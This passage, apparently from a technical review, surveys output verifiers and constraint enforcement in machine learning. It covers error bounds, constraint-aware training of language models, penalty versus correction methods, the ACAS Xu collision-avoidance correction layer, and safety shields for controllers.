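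Nishino and colleagues also prove a version for a tighter kind of limit, based on local Rademacher complexity. This measure includes only functions whose average squared value is small, on the grounds that a good learning algorithm ends up among models with low loss. Their Theorem 6.3 shows that an existing limit on this measure for a family of kernel-based classifiers holds unchanged under any requirement. Going from 10 classes to 1,000 multiplies the factor K in Theorem 6.1 by 100, but the corresponding factor in Theorem 6.3 by only about 2.4 with a suitable choice of norm.

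### The cost of checking during training

Let S_0 be the training examples whose recorded answer violates the requirement, and S_1 the rest. Training needs at most K|S_1| + |S_0| evaluations of the requirement, where K is the number of classes. An example in S_0 needs only one evaluation, because every corrected model gets it wrong. An example in S_1 may need all K, to find which other classes the requirement allows. With 10 classes, 9,800 examples in S_1 and 200 in S_0, the maximum is 98,200 evaluations.

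The requirement does not depend on the model, so the developer can store the results and reuse them in every pass over the data. A million examples and 1,000 classes produce about a billion yes-or-no results, which fit in 125 megabytes. The count does not include the search for the best model, and Nishino and colleagues warn that some requirements may make this search harder than without a verifier.

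### Sequences, trees and other structured outputs

When an output has many parts, such as a label for each word in a sentence, a model usually computes its score as a sum over small groups of parts. For example, it might score each pair of neighbouring labels and add up the results. Theorem 6.4 of Nishino and colleagues uses a form of Rademacher complexity built on these groups:

L_D(h_c) ≤ L_S,ρ(h_c) + (4√2/ρ) R_m^G(H) + B √(log(1/δ) / 2m)

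Here the training loss is a margin loss for structured outputs, R_m^G(H) is the complexity over the groups, and B is the largest possible loss on one example. As in Theorem 6.1, the requirement affects only the training loss.

This is more surprising than the result for simple classes, because a requirement can link parts that the model scores separately. For example, "the sentence must contain exactly one verb" involves every label at once, so the corrected score is no longer a sum over neighbouring pairs. The proof handles this by comparing two models at a time, since the complexity limit depends only on the differences between their scores. For any output, correction either leaves both scores unchanged or replaces both with −M, so two corrected models never differ by more than the original models did.

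However, a limit on error does not help find the best allowed output. Suppose a model plans a route through 20 stops by scoring each pair of consecutive stops. If it may repeat stops, a standard method finds the best route after checking 19 × 20 × 20 = 7,600 combinations of position and pair. If the verifier requires the route to visit every stop exactly once, the task becomes a version of the travelling-salesman problem, which has no known polynomial-time solution. A verifier added after training has to solve this problem once per prediction. Training with the verifier in place also requires finding the best-scoring rival output for each training example every time the weights change.

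### Letting the model skip what the filter enforces

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a filter can remove the tokens that would break a rule before the model chooses. Ordinary training also teaches the model to avoid those tokens, even though the filter will remove them anyway. In *Constraint-Aware Training*, Kim (2026) asks two questions that the theorems above leave open: whether the model can skip learning this, and whether skipping it saves capacity and data.

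Kim splits the cross-entropy loss into two parts. If the correct next token has probability p(y) and all the allowed tokens together have probability p(S), then

−log p(y) = −log p(S) − log( p(y) / p(S) )

The support loss, −log p(S), grows as the model puts more probability on forbidden tokens. The rest of the loss, which Kim calls the constraint-aware loss, depends only on how the model divides probability among the allowed tokens. Suppose a program may use the variables x and y at some point but not z, the correct token is x, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The full loss is 1.204, the sum of a support loss of 0.511 and a constraint-aware loss of 0.693. If the probabilities change to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, the support loss falls but the constraint-aware loss stays at 0.693, because x and y are still equally likely.

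Kim trains on the constraint-aware loss alone. This is learning-time verification with cross-entropy in place of the margin loss, since training adjusts the model for how it performs after filtering. Kim proves that minimizing this loss fits the filtered probabilities to the frequencies in the training data, provided that the filter never forbids a token that occurs there. This condition is stricter than the one in Theorem 6.1 because a forbidden training answer adds at most 1 to the total margin loss but makes the constraint-aware loss infinite, since its filtered probability is zero.

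### Three theorems on model size and data

Kim's theorem on width concerns the last step of a language model, which turns a list of numbers into a score for every token. The length of this list is the width. Suppose the filter allows at most q tokens at a time, and these can be any q tokens from a pool of at least 2q + 1. To match every set of target probabilities as closely as desired, the model needs a width of q − 1 if the filter removes the disallowed tokens, and 2q if it doesn't.

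With five variable names of which two are in scope, the widths are 1 with the filter and 4 without it. A model of width 1 might compute a single number h and give the names the scores 0, h, 2h, 3h and 4h. The right h can produce any ratio between the probabilities of whichever two names the filter allows. Without the filter, the first or the last name always gets the top score, unless all five tie, so the model can never favour the second and the fourth.

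The theorem on depth concerns rules that a network needs several layers to compute. Suppose the value of an arithmetic formula determines which of five separate groups of names is allowed. If the model gives a wrong group more probability than the right one, the right one has at most half the probability, and the support loss is at least log 2, or 0.69. A model trained in the ordinary way can therefore reach a low loss only if it has enough layers to evaluate most of the formulas, while a model that relies on the filter doesn't need those layers. The argument requires groups that do not overlap, so it does not cover the rule about variables in scope.

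The theorem on data has the strongest assumptions. It states that, with the filter in use, the expected loss of the constraint-aware model is no higher than that of the ordinary model trained on the same number of examples. Kim proves it for idealized, linear training that makes the smallest change fitting the data exactly. Ordinary training must also fit conditions about forbidden tokens, and Kim assumes that the extra change this requires has no average effect on the filtered predictions for new text. The extra change then acts as random noise, which can raise the expected loss but not lower it. This assumption excludes the possibility that learning the rule could also help the model choose among the allowed tokens, which is the main way ordinary training might do better. Kim acknowledges that the experiments do not show that the assumption holds for real training.

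### Results on synthetic languages

Kim tested each theorem by training small transformers on artificial languages with known target probabilities. In the width and data tests, 12 of 61 variable names were in scope at a time, and a function name determined how likely each of the 12 was. The depth test used the arithmetic formulas. The table gives the excess loss, which is the loss above the lowest possible value.

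| Test | Constraint-aware training, with filter | Ordinary training, with filter | Ordinary training, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 64 | 0.0005 | 0.027 | 0.054 |
| 2 layers | 0.00003 | 0.0016 | 1.10 |
| 8 layers | 0.00003 | 0.0016 | 0.53 |
| 2.4 million training pairs | 0.0004 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| 36 million training pairs | 0.00007 | 0.007 | 0.022 |

The fairest comparison is between the two columns with the filter in use. There, constraint-aware training has roughly 50 to 100 times less excess loss than ordinary training, and it does better with 2.4 million training pairs than ordinary training does with 36 million. The width test also closely matched the theorem, which gives a minimum width of 11 for this language. The excess loss of the constraint-aware models fell from 0.01 at width 10 to 0.0004 at width 11. When Kim kept the same 12 names in scope throughout, the two methods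 did about equally well, which suggests that ordinary training does worse because it has to track a rule whose result keeps changing.

These ratios exaggerate the practical benefit in the depth test. Adding the filter to an ordinary two-layer model cuts its excess loss from 1.10 to 0.0016, which leaves almost nothing for constraint-aware training to improve. There is more room for improvement in the scope test, where the ordinary model's excess loss is 0.027, about a tenth of the 0.28 that results from guessing evenly among the allowed names.

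### Larger models and dependence on the filter

The gains look much smaller when developers fine-tune an existing large model. In *Eliminating Out-of-Domain Recommendations in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied essentially the same loss to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that recommends products by writing their titles. They measured how often a user's actual next item was among ten recommendations. Using the filter during training as well, rather than only afterwards, changed this rate from 7.49% to 7.46% for video games, from 14.00% to 14.43% for films and from 5.81% to 6.05% for toys.

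English, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, report larger gains with this loss, especially when training data are scarce. But the systems they compared against were trained without this loss and also ran without the grammar filter, so the results don't separate the effect of training from the effect of the filter. They also prove that the filtered loss is never higher than the ordinary loss, but this doesn't show that the trained model is better, because the filtered loss leaves out one kind of mistake.

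Reinforcement learning can also train a model with a filter in place. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) had Llama models generate practice outputs under a grammar filter and rewarded the better ones. This raised scores by an average of 9.8 points over the original models with the same filter. A different reward, given only for outputs to which the original model assigned high probability, lowered the smallest model's score on a text classification task from 38.4 to 28.8.

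A model that does not learn the rule cannot work without its filter. In Kim's formula test, the constraint-aware models on their own favoured the right group of names only about one time in five, which is no better than chance. The ordinary eight-layer models did so at least 95% of the time on formulas with up to seven operators, so an ordinary model still follows much of the rule if the filter fails or someone switches it off. As a possible compromise, Kim suggests keeping the support loss in training but giving it less weight, and leaves this for future work.

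Changing the rule may be less of a problem. Liao and colleagues trained a model with the filter for toys and then tested it on films with the filter for films. The model found the user's next item 9.53% of the time, against 7.43% for a model trained without the filter. But the new filter did the same kind of job with a different list of titles, and Tuccio and colleagues expect to have to repeat their training for a new grammar.

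## Proofs comparing a verifier with training against violations

A developer who knows the requirement before training can penalize violations instead of training with a verifier in place. *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) compares the two methods mathematically and finds that they change the training objective in opposite directions. A penalty works well if the most accurate model in the hypothesis class rarely breaks the requirement, while correction by a verifier works well if the requirement rarely forbids the true answer.

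The analysis covers classification tasks in which every input has one true label and the model f outputs softmax probabilities. The loss L(f) is the average probability the model assigns to wrong labels, a smoothed version of the 0-1 error. The violation rate V(f) is the average probability it assigns to forbidden labels. Because V(f) is based on probabilities rather than final choices, a model can have a violation rate of 20% without ever choosing a forbidden label.

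A small example shows how the methods differ. Suppose there are three labels, the requirement always forbids one of them, and the true label is always one of the other two. The hypothesis class contains three models, and each gives the same probabilities on every input:

| Model | True label | Other allowed label | Forbidden label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
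| 3 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Ordinary training with enough data selects Model 1, because it gives the true label the highest probability.

### How a penalty biases training

Penalty training selects the model with the lowest L(f) + ρV(f), where ρ sets the weight of violations. With ρ = 1, the sums are 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60 for Model 1, 0.45 + 0.01 = 0.46 for Model 2 and 0.50 + 0.45 = 0.95 for Model 3. Training now selects Model 2, which predicts worse than Model 1 but violates less. Any ρ above about 0.26 gives the same choice.

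Wang and colleagues limit the size of this bias. Let f_0 be the model with the lowest loss, f_∞ the model with the lowest violation rate, and f_ρ the model that penalty training selects. Then

L(f_0) ≤ L(f_ρ) ≤ L(f_0) + ρ(V(f_0) − V(f_∞))

The upper limit holds because the penalized sum of f_ρ is no higher than that of f_0, and no model has a violation rate below V(f_∞). In the example with ρ = 1, the limit is 0.40 + 0.19 = 0.59 and the actual loss is 0.45. The bias is zero if the most accurate model also has the lowest violation rate.

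A second inequality limits the violations that remain:

V(f_ρ) ≤ V(f_∞) + 1/ρ

A developer therefore needs ρ = 100 to guarantee a violation rate within 1 percentage point of the lowest in the class. But the limit on the bias is then 100 times the difference in violation rates, which is 19 in the example. Since the loss cannot exceed 1, the proof no longer rules out a large bias, though the actual bias may be much smaller than the limit.

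Even a very large penalty cannot reduce violations below the lowest rate of any model in the class. Suppose the class consists of linear models with four labels, features of length at most 1, and weights with a combined length of at most 1, and the requirement always forbids the fourth label. The scores then cannot differ by much, and every model gives the forbidden label a probability of at least 9.5%. A strict verifier would reduce this to zero for any of them. Wang and colleagues point out that, because the requirement is known, the developer can add a model to the class that spreads its probability over the allowed labels. This makes the lowest violation rate as small as the developer likes, but the added model predicts no better than a random choice among those labels.

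### Why a penalty can reduce the need for labelled data

The bias has a compensating benefit. A penalty steers training towards models that violate little, which form a smaller class than H and may have less capacity to fit noise. If unlabelled examples are plentiful, the error bound of Wang and colleagues is approximately

L(trained model) ≤ L(f_0) + ρ(V(f_0) − V(f_∞)) + R_m(H_low) + confidence term

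Here H_low is the set of models whose violation rate is at most V(f_∞) + 1/ρ, and R_m is again Rademacher complexity. A larger ρ shrinks H_low but may increase the bias. The unlabelled examples are used to estimate the violations.

A verifier, by contrast, leaves the complexity of the class unchanged, as Wang and colleagues prove for both soft and strict correction. A penalty could therefore do better than a verifier when labelled examples are scarce, unlabelled ones are plentiful and an accurate model can also be compliant.

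The benefit may be small. For linear models with K classes and one label that is always forbidden, Wang and colleagues show that a sufficiently low violation rate reduces the limit on complexity from √(K/m) to the average of √(K/m) and √((K − s)/m). Here s depends on the mean and spread of the features and cannot exceed 1, so the reduction is at most 7% with four classes and less than 3% with ten. A requirement that few models come close to meeting would rule out more of the possible models and could help more.

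### Penalties in practice

Developers usually train with cross-entropy versions of both terms. The penalty is then −log of the total probability of the allowed labels. This penalty, known as the semantic loss, is the same as the support loss that Kim removes from training.

Other penalties are common. *An Analysis under a Unified Formulation of Learning Algorithms with Output Constraints* (Song and Lee, 2024) describes two main ways to turn a rule into a penalty. One replaces logical operations such as "and" with arithmetic on the model's probabilities. This takes little computation, but some rules are hard to express in the required form. The other samples outputs from the model and rewards those that comply. It works for any rule that a program can check, but sampling takes more computation.

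Methods also differ in how they weight the penalty. Many keep the weight fixed throughout training, while others increase it from zero. Song and Lee propose comparing the directions in which the main task's loss and the penalty would change the model's parameters. If reducing violations would undo progress on the main task, their algorithm removes the conflicting part of the change. In their experiments on three language tasks, this did better than a fixed or steadily increasing weight.

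### Soft and strict correction

For correction at inference time, Wang and colleagues subtract a number μ from the score of every forbidden label:

f^μ(x, y) = f(x, y), if c(x, y) = 1

f^μ(x, y) = f(x, y) − μ, if c(x, y) = 0

This is equivalent to multiplying each forbidden label's probability by e^(−μ) and then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1. The factor is 0.37 when μ = 1 and 0.10 when μ = 2.3. It is zero when μ = ∞, which gives a strict verifier with the best-score repair rule.

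Any finite μ gives a soft correction, which loses the verifier's guarantee. If a forbidden label's score is more than μ above the best allowed score, the forbidden label still ranks above every allowed label after the correction. With μ = 2.3, this happens when the model assigns the forbidden label more than ten times the probability of any allowed one.

In return, a soft correction can tolerate a requirement that is sometimes wrong. Theorem 4.3 of Wang and colleagues states that some μ above zero lowers the cross-entropy loss if and only if

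V(f) > η

where η is the noise rate of the requirement. Correction therefore helps when the model gives forbidden labels more probability, on average, than they deserve.

As μ increases, the rescaling raises the probability of every allowed label. This lowers the loss wherever the true label is allowed and raises it wherever the true label is forbidden. Together, these effects make the average loss fall at the rate V(f^μ) − η. Since V(f^μ) shrinks as μ grows, the loss falls until the corrected model's violation rate equals the noise rate η, and then it starts to rise. If V(f) is no higher than η, the loss never falls.

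Adding up these changes gives a guaranteed minimum for the improvement:

reduction in loss ≥ V(f)(1 − e^(−μ)) − μη

For a violation rate of 0.10 and a noise rate of 0.01, the minimum reduction at μ = 1 is 0.10 × 0.632 − 0.01, or about 0.053. At μ = 2.3 it is 0.10 × 0.900 − 0.023, or about 0.067. The table compares these minimums with the exact reductions for a model that gives one forbidden label a 10% probability on every input.

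| μ | Guaranteed reduction in loss | Exact reduction for this model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.055 |
| 2.3 | 0.067 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.049 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| ∞ | None | None: the loss becomes infinite |

The best value of μ for this model is 2.4, at which the model gives the forbidden label a probability of exactly 1%, the same as the noise rate. Any value from 1 to 5 gives most of the benefit.

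### Why strict correction can have an infinite loss

A strict verifier gives forbidden labels a probability of zero, so a single example whose true label is forbidden makes the average cross-entropy loss infinite, as with Kim's constraint-aware loss. This happens for any noise rate above zero, however much the verifier improves predictions on the other examples.

Other losses can improve even when strict correction makes the cross-entropy loss infinite. Suppose the model in the table gives the true label a probability of 0.8 on the 99% of inputs where the requirement allows it, and 0.1 on the remaining 1%. Strict correction raises the 0.8 to 0.889 and lowers the 0.1 to zero, so the average probability given to wrong labels falls from 0.207 to 0.120. By the elementary bound on corrections, the 0-1 error can rise by at most the noise rate, which is 1 percentage point. An infinite cross-entropy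 loss is a serious problem for a system that relies on exact probabilities, but it does not mean that the system's choices are much worse.

Wang and colleagues prove weaker results for these other losses. For the average probability given to wrong labels, they find a condition that guarantees some correction helps, but correction may also help without it. For the hinge loss, which depends on the difference between the best score and the true label's score, they find a condition that is necessary for correction to help but may not be sufficient. The rule that compares V(f) with η is exact only for cross-entropy.

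*Gradient-based Inference for Networks with Output Constraints* (2017) compares strict and flexible correction on the task of finding the phrases in a sentence that describe who did what to whom, using requirements that were sometimes wrong. A strict search for allowed outputs lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 6.92 points. A more flexible method, which uses gradients to push the output towards compliance, raised it by 0.47 points. The flexible method tended to predict no phrase instead of a wrong one, so its precision rose while its recall fell slightly. It does not subtract a fixed μ, so the experiment supports the general case for soft correction but does not test Theorem 4.3.

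### When the requirement never forbids the truth

With a noise rate of zero, strict correction is the best choice under cross-entropy, because increasing μ never raises the loss. The loss falls by exactly

V_CE(f) = average of −log(total probability of the allowed labels)

which is the semantic loss of the uncorrected model. Model 1, for example, gives the true label a probability of 0.6 and the forbidden label 0.2. Its loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51. Removing the forbidden label raises the true label's probability to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so the loss falls to 0.29. The difference of 0.22 is −log 0.8.

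A model that gives much of its probability to forbidden labels therefore gains the most from correction. This changes which model a developer should want. If L_CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the two kinds of training minimize different quantities:

- Penalty training minimizes L_CE(f) + ρV_CE(f).
- Training with a strict verifier in place minimizes L_CE(f) − V_CE(f).

Wang and colleagues call this contrast a fundamental difference and write that training through the verifier encourages large violations. This is true only in the sense that, if two models have the same ordinary loss, the one that violates more has the lower loss after correction. Subtracting V_CE(f) from the ordinary loss gives what Kim calls the constraint-aware loss, which does not reward violations in themselves.

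The methods can also be seen as adding V_CE(f) to the constraint-aware loss with different weights. The weight is 0 when training with a verifier in place, 1 in ordinary training and 1 + ρ with a penalty. Kim's suggested compromise uses a weight between 0 and 1.

In the example with three models, each method selects a different one:

| Model | Ordinary loss | Loss plus penalty (ρ = 1) | Loss after strict correction |
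|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.51** | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.60 | **0.61** | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 1.29 | **0.10** |

The lowest loss in each column is in bold. Model 3 looks worst before correction, but it puts nearly all of its mistaken probability on the forbidden label, which the verifier removes. Model 2 puts nearly all of its mistaken probability on the other allowed label, so the verifier can barely improve it. A developer who trains with a penalty and adds a verifier later gets a loss of 0.59, twice the loss from ordinary training followed by the same verifier.

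These differences are in the probabilities and may not change the final choices. All three models give the true label the highest probability, so a system that always picks the top label would make no errors with any of them. The differences matter if the system draws its outputs at random, as language models often do, or if another program uses the probabilities.

### Training before or after adding the verifier

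Wang and colleagues summarize the case for training with the verifier in place: "the best constrained model is not the constrained best model". In the example, the best ordinary model has a loss of 0.29 after correction, while the model that performs best after correction has a loss of 0.10.

Their proof also leads to a limit on how much this training can gain. Let f_post be the model with the lowest ordinary loss and f_on the one with the lowest loss after correction. The corrected loss of f_post exceeds that of f_on by at most

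V_CE(f_on) − V_CE(f_post)

This holds because f_post has the lower ordinary loss, so f_on can outperform it only by gaining more from correction. For Models 3 and 1, the limit is 0.60 − 0.22 = 0.38, and the actual difference is 0.19. If all the accurate models in a class violate the requirement about equally, training with the verifier in place can help very little.

Nishino and colleagues showed in 2024 that cross-entropy preserves the relative error. The advantage of f_on is compatible with this result, provided that the ideal model in their comparison is the best of all predictors, as in the earlier discussion of models A and B. Their description of the ideal model fits this reading but does not confirm it. In this example, correction lowers the loss of all three models, but by such different amounts that their order changes.

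If the requirement never rules out a true label, correction cannot widen the gap between any model and the best possible predictor. For an input whose labels have true probabilities p(y) and model probabilities q(y), this gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)). Correction divides the q(y) of each allowed label by q(C), the total probability that the model gives to the allowed labels. The gap therefore changes by log q(C), which is never positive.

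If the requirement sometimes forbids the true label, a strict verifier has infinite loss, as does every other predictor that obeys the requirement. Losses can then be compared only on examples whose true label is allowed. The divergence before correction is the sum of three nonnegative parts: the error in the total probability of the allowed labels, the error in dividing probability among them, and the error in dividing it among the forbidden labels. Correction leaves only the second part, so it still cannot increase the total divergence.

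However, the average gap per remaining example can grow. In the recommender example where one model swaps the probabilities of items 1 and 2, the gap between the models is 0.45 per user before correction. Half of the users pick the forbidden item, and leaving them out doubles the average to 0.90. Whether correction preserves the gap on noisy data therefore depends on whether the average includes users whose choice the requirement forbids.

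Training through the verifier may take too much computation when an output has many parts. It requires computing the total probability of all allowed outputs, which is #P-complete for an arbitrary logical rule, so it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. The semantic loss uses the same total, so penalty training has the same difficulty. To reduce the computation, Wang and colleagues mention replacing the exact problem with an easier approximation, or solving it exactly only once every few training steps.

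### Using a penalty and a correction together

A developer can train through a soft correction and also penalize the violations that remain after it. Wang and colleagues prove that this gives a lower cross-entropy loss than the best uncorrected model if correction improves that model and

ρ < (V_CE(f_post) − μη) / V_CE(f_post^μ) − 1

where f_post^μ is the best uncorrected model after soft correction. With Model 1 and a noise rate of zero, ρ can be as high as 1.5 at μ = 1 and 8.0 at μ = 2.3. A stronger correction leaves fewer violations to penalize, so a larger ρ does less harm. But it also leaves the penalty less to do. At μ = ∞, every corrected model has a violation rate of zero, so the penalty cannot distinguish between them and no longer reduces the complexity of the class.

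This theorem sets a low standard because it compares the combination with a model that has no correction. Adding a strict verifier to Model 1 after ordinary training already lowers its loss from 0.51 to 0.29, and the theorem does not show that the penalty improves on correction alone. The penalty can do so only through the smaller class and the savings in labelled data, which matter less as the amount of data grows.

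If the developer instead trains with a penalty and adds the correction afterwards, a large penalty can make the correction useless. Wang and colleagues show that no μ above zero lowers the cross-entropy loss of f_ρ if η is greater than V(f_∞) and

ρ ≥ 1 / (η − V(f_∞))

The penalty has then reduced the model's violation rate to the noise rate or below, and Theorem 4.3 rules out any improvement. If the class contains a model with no violations, this happens by ρ = 100 for a noise rate of 1% and by ρ = 20 for a noise rate of 5%. It may happen at a smaller ρ, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. When the noise rate is zero, the condition can never hold, and strict correction never increases the loss.

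"Useless" here refers only to the loss. With ρ = 100, a model may still give forbidden labels an average probability of up to 1%, and the penalty does not control how that probability is spread across inputs. An operator who cannot accept any violations still needs the strict verifier.

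## Experiments with classifiers and controllers

The proofs limit how much error a verifier can add, but experiments are needed to measure the actual effect, which depends on how often a network breaks its requirement and how good the replacement outputs are. Leino and colleagues ran such experiments on classifiers in 2021, mainly for aircraft collision avoidance. Several papers from 2026 test verifiers on controllers, such as programs that steer robots. A controller's output changes its next input, so a verifier that checks only the current output can let the system drift into a state where the verifier must forbid every output.

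### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu began as a table of about 2 gigabytes that listed advice for each combination of distance, angles, speeds and time until the two aircraft come too close in height. Many unmanned aircraft cannot store a table that large, so engineers trained 45 neural networks to approximate it, one for each combination of the previous advice and a rounded value of the time. Each network takes the distance, angles and speeds as its five inputs, has six hidden layers of 50 units, and outputs five scores.

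An approximation can differ from the table in dangerous ways. Other researchers wrote ten safety properties for the networks and checked them with a solver. Nine networks satisfied every property that applied to them, and 36 did not. Nine of the ten properties concern the order of the scores, which the correction layer can enforce. The tenth limits the value of a single score.

The earlier rule about head-on approaches is one of the nine. It applies when both aircraft are fast and the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying in nearly the opposite direction. At least one of the four turns must then outscore "clear of conflict".

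The rules cover the whole order of the scores because lower scores can also affect ACAS Xu's advice. Its sensors are imprecise, so it averages each score over the states the aircraft might be in and picks the advice with the highest average. This averaging can undo the guarantee. Suppose two states are equally likely. "Clear of conflict" scores 9 in both, a left turn scores 10 in the first and 0 in the second, and a right turn scores 0 in the first and 10 in the second. The scores in each state obey the rule, but the averages are 9, 5 and 5, so the system still advises "clear of conflict". A verifier would have to check the choice made from the averages to prevent this.

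### How the layer reorders the scores

Another of the properties applies when the intruder is far away and much slower. "Clear of conflict" must then not have the lowest score. Leino and colleagues work through a case in which a network breaks this rule even though its top choice, a weak left turn, is correct:

| Advice | Network's score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 100 | 300 |
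| Weak left | 900 | 900 |
| Weak right | 300 | 140 |
| Strong left | 140 | 100 |
| Strong right | 500 | 500 |

The layer makes the correction in five steps.

1. It checks the input against the condition of every rule and collects the rules that apply. Only one applies here, and there are four ways to satisfy it, since "clear of conflict" may outscore any of the four turns.
2. It checks whether the scores already satisfy these rules. If they do, it passes them on unchanged.
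3. It lists the ways to satisfy the rules, starting with those that let the network's top class stay on top. Putting "clear of conflict" above weak left would displace the top class, so that option goes last.
4. It takes the first option that is possible, which here puts "clear of conflict" above weak right. To test whether an option is possible, the layer draws an arrow from each class to every class it must outscore. An ordering exists exactly when the arrows do not form a loop.
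5. It arranges the classes in an order that fits the arrows, with weak left first, and assigns the network's own scores to them from highest to lowest.

Swapping only the scores of "clear of conflict" and strong left would also have satisfied the rule, and it would have been a smaller change because it left weak right alone. The layer tries to preserve the order of the lower ranks, but its only guarantee concerns the top class. If the correct class can always come first in an allowed ordering, the noise rate is zero and the layer never makes a right answer wrong.

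### Violations and accuracy

Leino and colleagues compared their layer with ART, a training method whose loss includes a penalty for violations. If the penalty reaches zero, the network provably meets the requirement, but training may never reach that point. They also tested both methods on a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. This network has 500 robustness rules, each covering a small region around one sample input.

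| Test | Method | Requirement guaranteed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 unsafe ACAS Xu networks | Original | 0 of 36 networks | 100.0% |
| | ART | 36 of 36 networks | 94.4% |
| | Correction layer | 36 of 36 networks | 100.0% |
| Vehicle collisions | Original | 328 of 500 rules | 99.9% |
| | ART | 481 of 500 rules | 96.8% |
| | Correction layer | 500 of 500 rules | 99.9% |

ART also lowered accuracy to 94.3% on the nine ACAS Xu networks that were already safe. The comparison does not include a method that repairs the weights of a finished network.

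The perfect accuracy on ACAS Xu means full agreement with the original networks. Their training data are not public, so the test used 5,000 random inputs per network, labelled with that network's own answers. The original networks therefore score 100% by definition, and ART's retrained networks agree with them 94.4% of the time. None of the test inputs required the layer to change the top advice. In the vehicle test, no input broke a rule.

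These results show that the layer doesn't change acceptable answers, but they don't measure how good its replacements are. A solver can find violations in most of the ACAS Xu networks, but violations that would change the advice are so rare that thousands of random inputs triggered none. A verifier therefore reduces accuracy very little on typical inputs, and is useful in the rare cases that a test set is likely to miss.

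A third experiment, which produced far more violations, used CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs of 100 kinds of object in 20 groups of five. Leino and colleagues required a classifier's top five classes to all belong to the same group as its first choice. The original network broke this rule on about 98% of inputs and the corrected network on none. Accuracy did not fall, but the correction could not have changed it, because the rule constrains only the four classes below the first choice. The correction helps programs that use these lower-ranked classes, for example by averaging the scores of the top five classes over several photographs.

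Because the layer is differentiable, a developer can also train a network through it. Leino and colleagues tried a simple version of this and found no clear advantage over adding the layer after training, though they thought a more careful attempt might do better. Their result fits Wang and colleagues' limit on the gain from such training, which is small when all the accurate models violate the requirement about equally.

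### Time per prediction

| Network | Added time per input | Increase in prediction time |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.26 ms | Less than 8-fold |
| Vehicle collisions | About 0.5 ms | Less than 3-fold |
| CIFAR-100, small network | 0.77 ms | About 12-fold |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.82 ms | About 6-fold |

ResNet-50 has about 24 million parameters and the small network about 1 million, yet the added time differs by only about 5%. The delay is negligible for an aircraft that needs advice once a second. It matters more for bulk work, where an extra 0.82 ms per photograph adds almost 14 minutes to a million-photograph job that would otherwise take about three minutes.

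The search for an allowed ordering, which is NP-complete in general, could take far longer. Four rules with four alternatives each can produce 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 combinations, and each additional rule multiplies the number by four. Leino and colleagues tested whether this slows the search in practice by generating random rules. Adding rules or alternatives had little effect on the time, while adding classes increased it. The layer stops at the first combination that works, and with random rules it usually finds one early. Rules that nearly contradict one another could still make the search slow.

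### Why a controller must keep a safe action available

Suppose a car approaches a wall at 10 metres per second and needs 10 metres to stop. A verifier checks the controller's action every 0.1 seconds and forbids any action that would make the car hit the wall before the next check. At 5 metres from the wall, every action passes because the car moves only about 1 metre between checks. At 0.9 metres, every action fails, including full braking. The verifier's requirement did not include the condition needed to prevent the crash, which was that the car start braking at least 10 metres from the wall.

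A better requirement refers to a set of safe states. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, define it as follows. Let f(x, u, w) be the next state when the system is in state x, the controller takes action u and a disturbance w, such as a gust of wind, occurs. Then

c(x, u) = 1, if f(x, u, w) is in the safe set for every possible w

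c(x, u) = 0, otherwise

The safe set must also be robust control invariant, meaning that from every state in the set, at least one action keeps the next state in the set, whatever the disturbance. A system that starts in the set then always has an allowed action and never leaves. In the car example, the safe set contains only the states in which the distance to the wall is at least the braking distance.

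A verifier that enforces such a requirement on a controller is usually called a shield. When the controller π proposes an unsafe action, the shield of Stolz and colleagues makes the smallest change that restores safety:

corrected action = the u that minimizes ‖π(x) − u‖, among all u with c(x, u) = 1

If the controller proposes a force of 1.5 and the safe forces run from −2 to 0.4, the shield applies 0.4, the nearest safe force. This repair rule needs only the proposed action, so it works with any controller. But the nearest safe action isn't always the best one. If a robot must swerve around an obstacle and the controller is steering slightly left, the shield will steer it left even if going right is the shorter way to the goal.

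Corrections also change which states the controller reaches later, so the bound on added error for a fixed model doesn't apply to controllers. A violation rate measured without the shield may not accurately predict how often the shield will intervene.

### When the physical system changes

A shield computes its safe set from a model of the physical system, and that model can go out of date. Stolz and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. For each obstacle, the shield requires

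distance to the obstacle − m v² / 2F ≥ 0

where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force. The subtracted term is the braking distance. With m = 1 and F = 2, the values used in training, a vehicle moving at speed 2 needs a distance of 1 to stop. If worn brakes reduce F to 0.5, it needs a distance of 4, but the old shield still lets it come within 1.

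Stolz and colleagues varied the braking force from 0.5 to 3.5 and the mass from 0.4 to 1.6, and ran five trained controllers for 100 episodes in each setting. With the old shield, collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weak or the vehicle was heavy. Updating the shield's values eliminated the collisions without changing the controllers. The simulation gave the shield the correct new values, but the operator of a real vehicle would have to notice that the brakes had worn and measure by how much.

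Retraining the controllers to suit the updated shield made little difference in many settings. It helped mainly when the vehicle could accelerate harder than before. Stolz and colleagues partly attribute the small effect to the task being simple, and expect larger effects in more complex systems. They also found that with a lighter vehicle or stronger acceleration, the shield intervened more often, but the reward and the share of goals reached stayed about the same or improved.

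### Shielding compared with certificate repair

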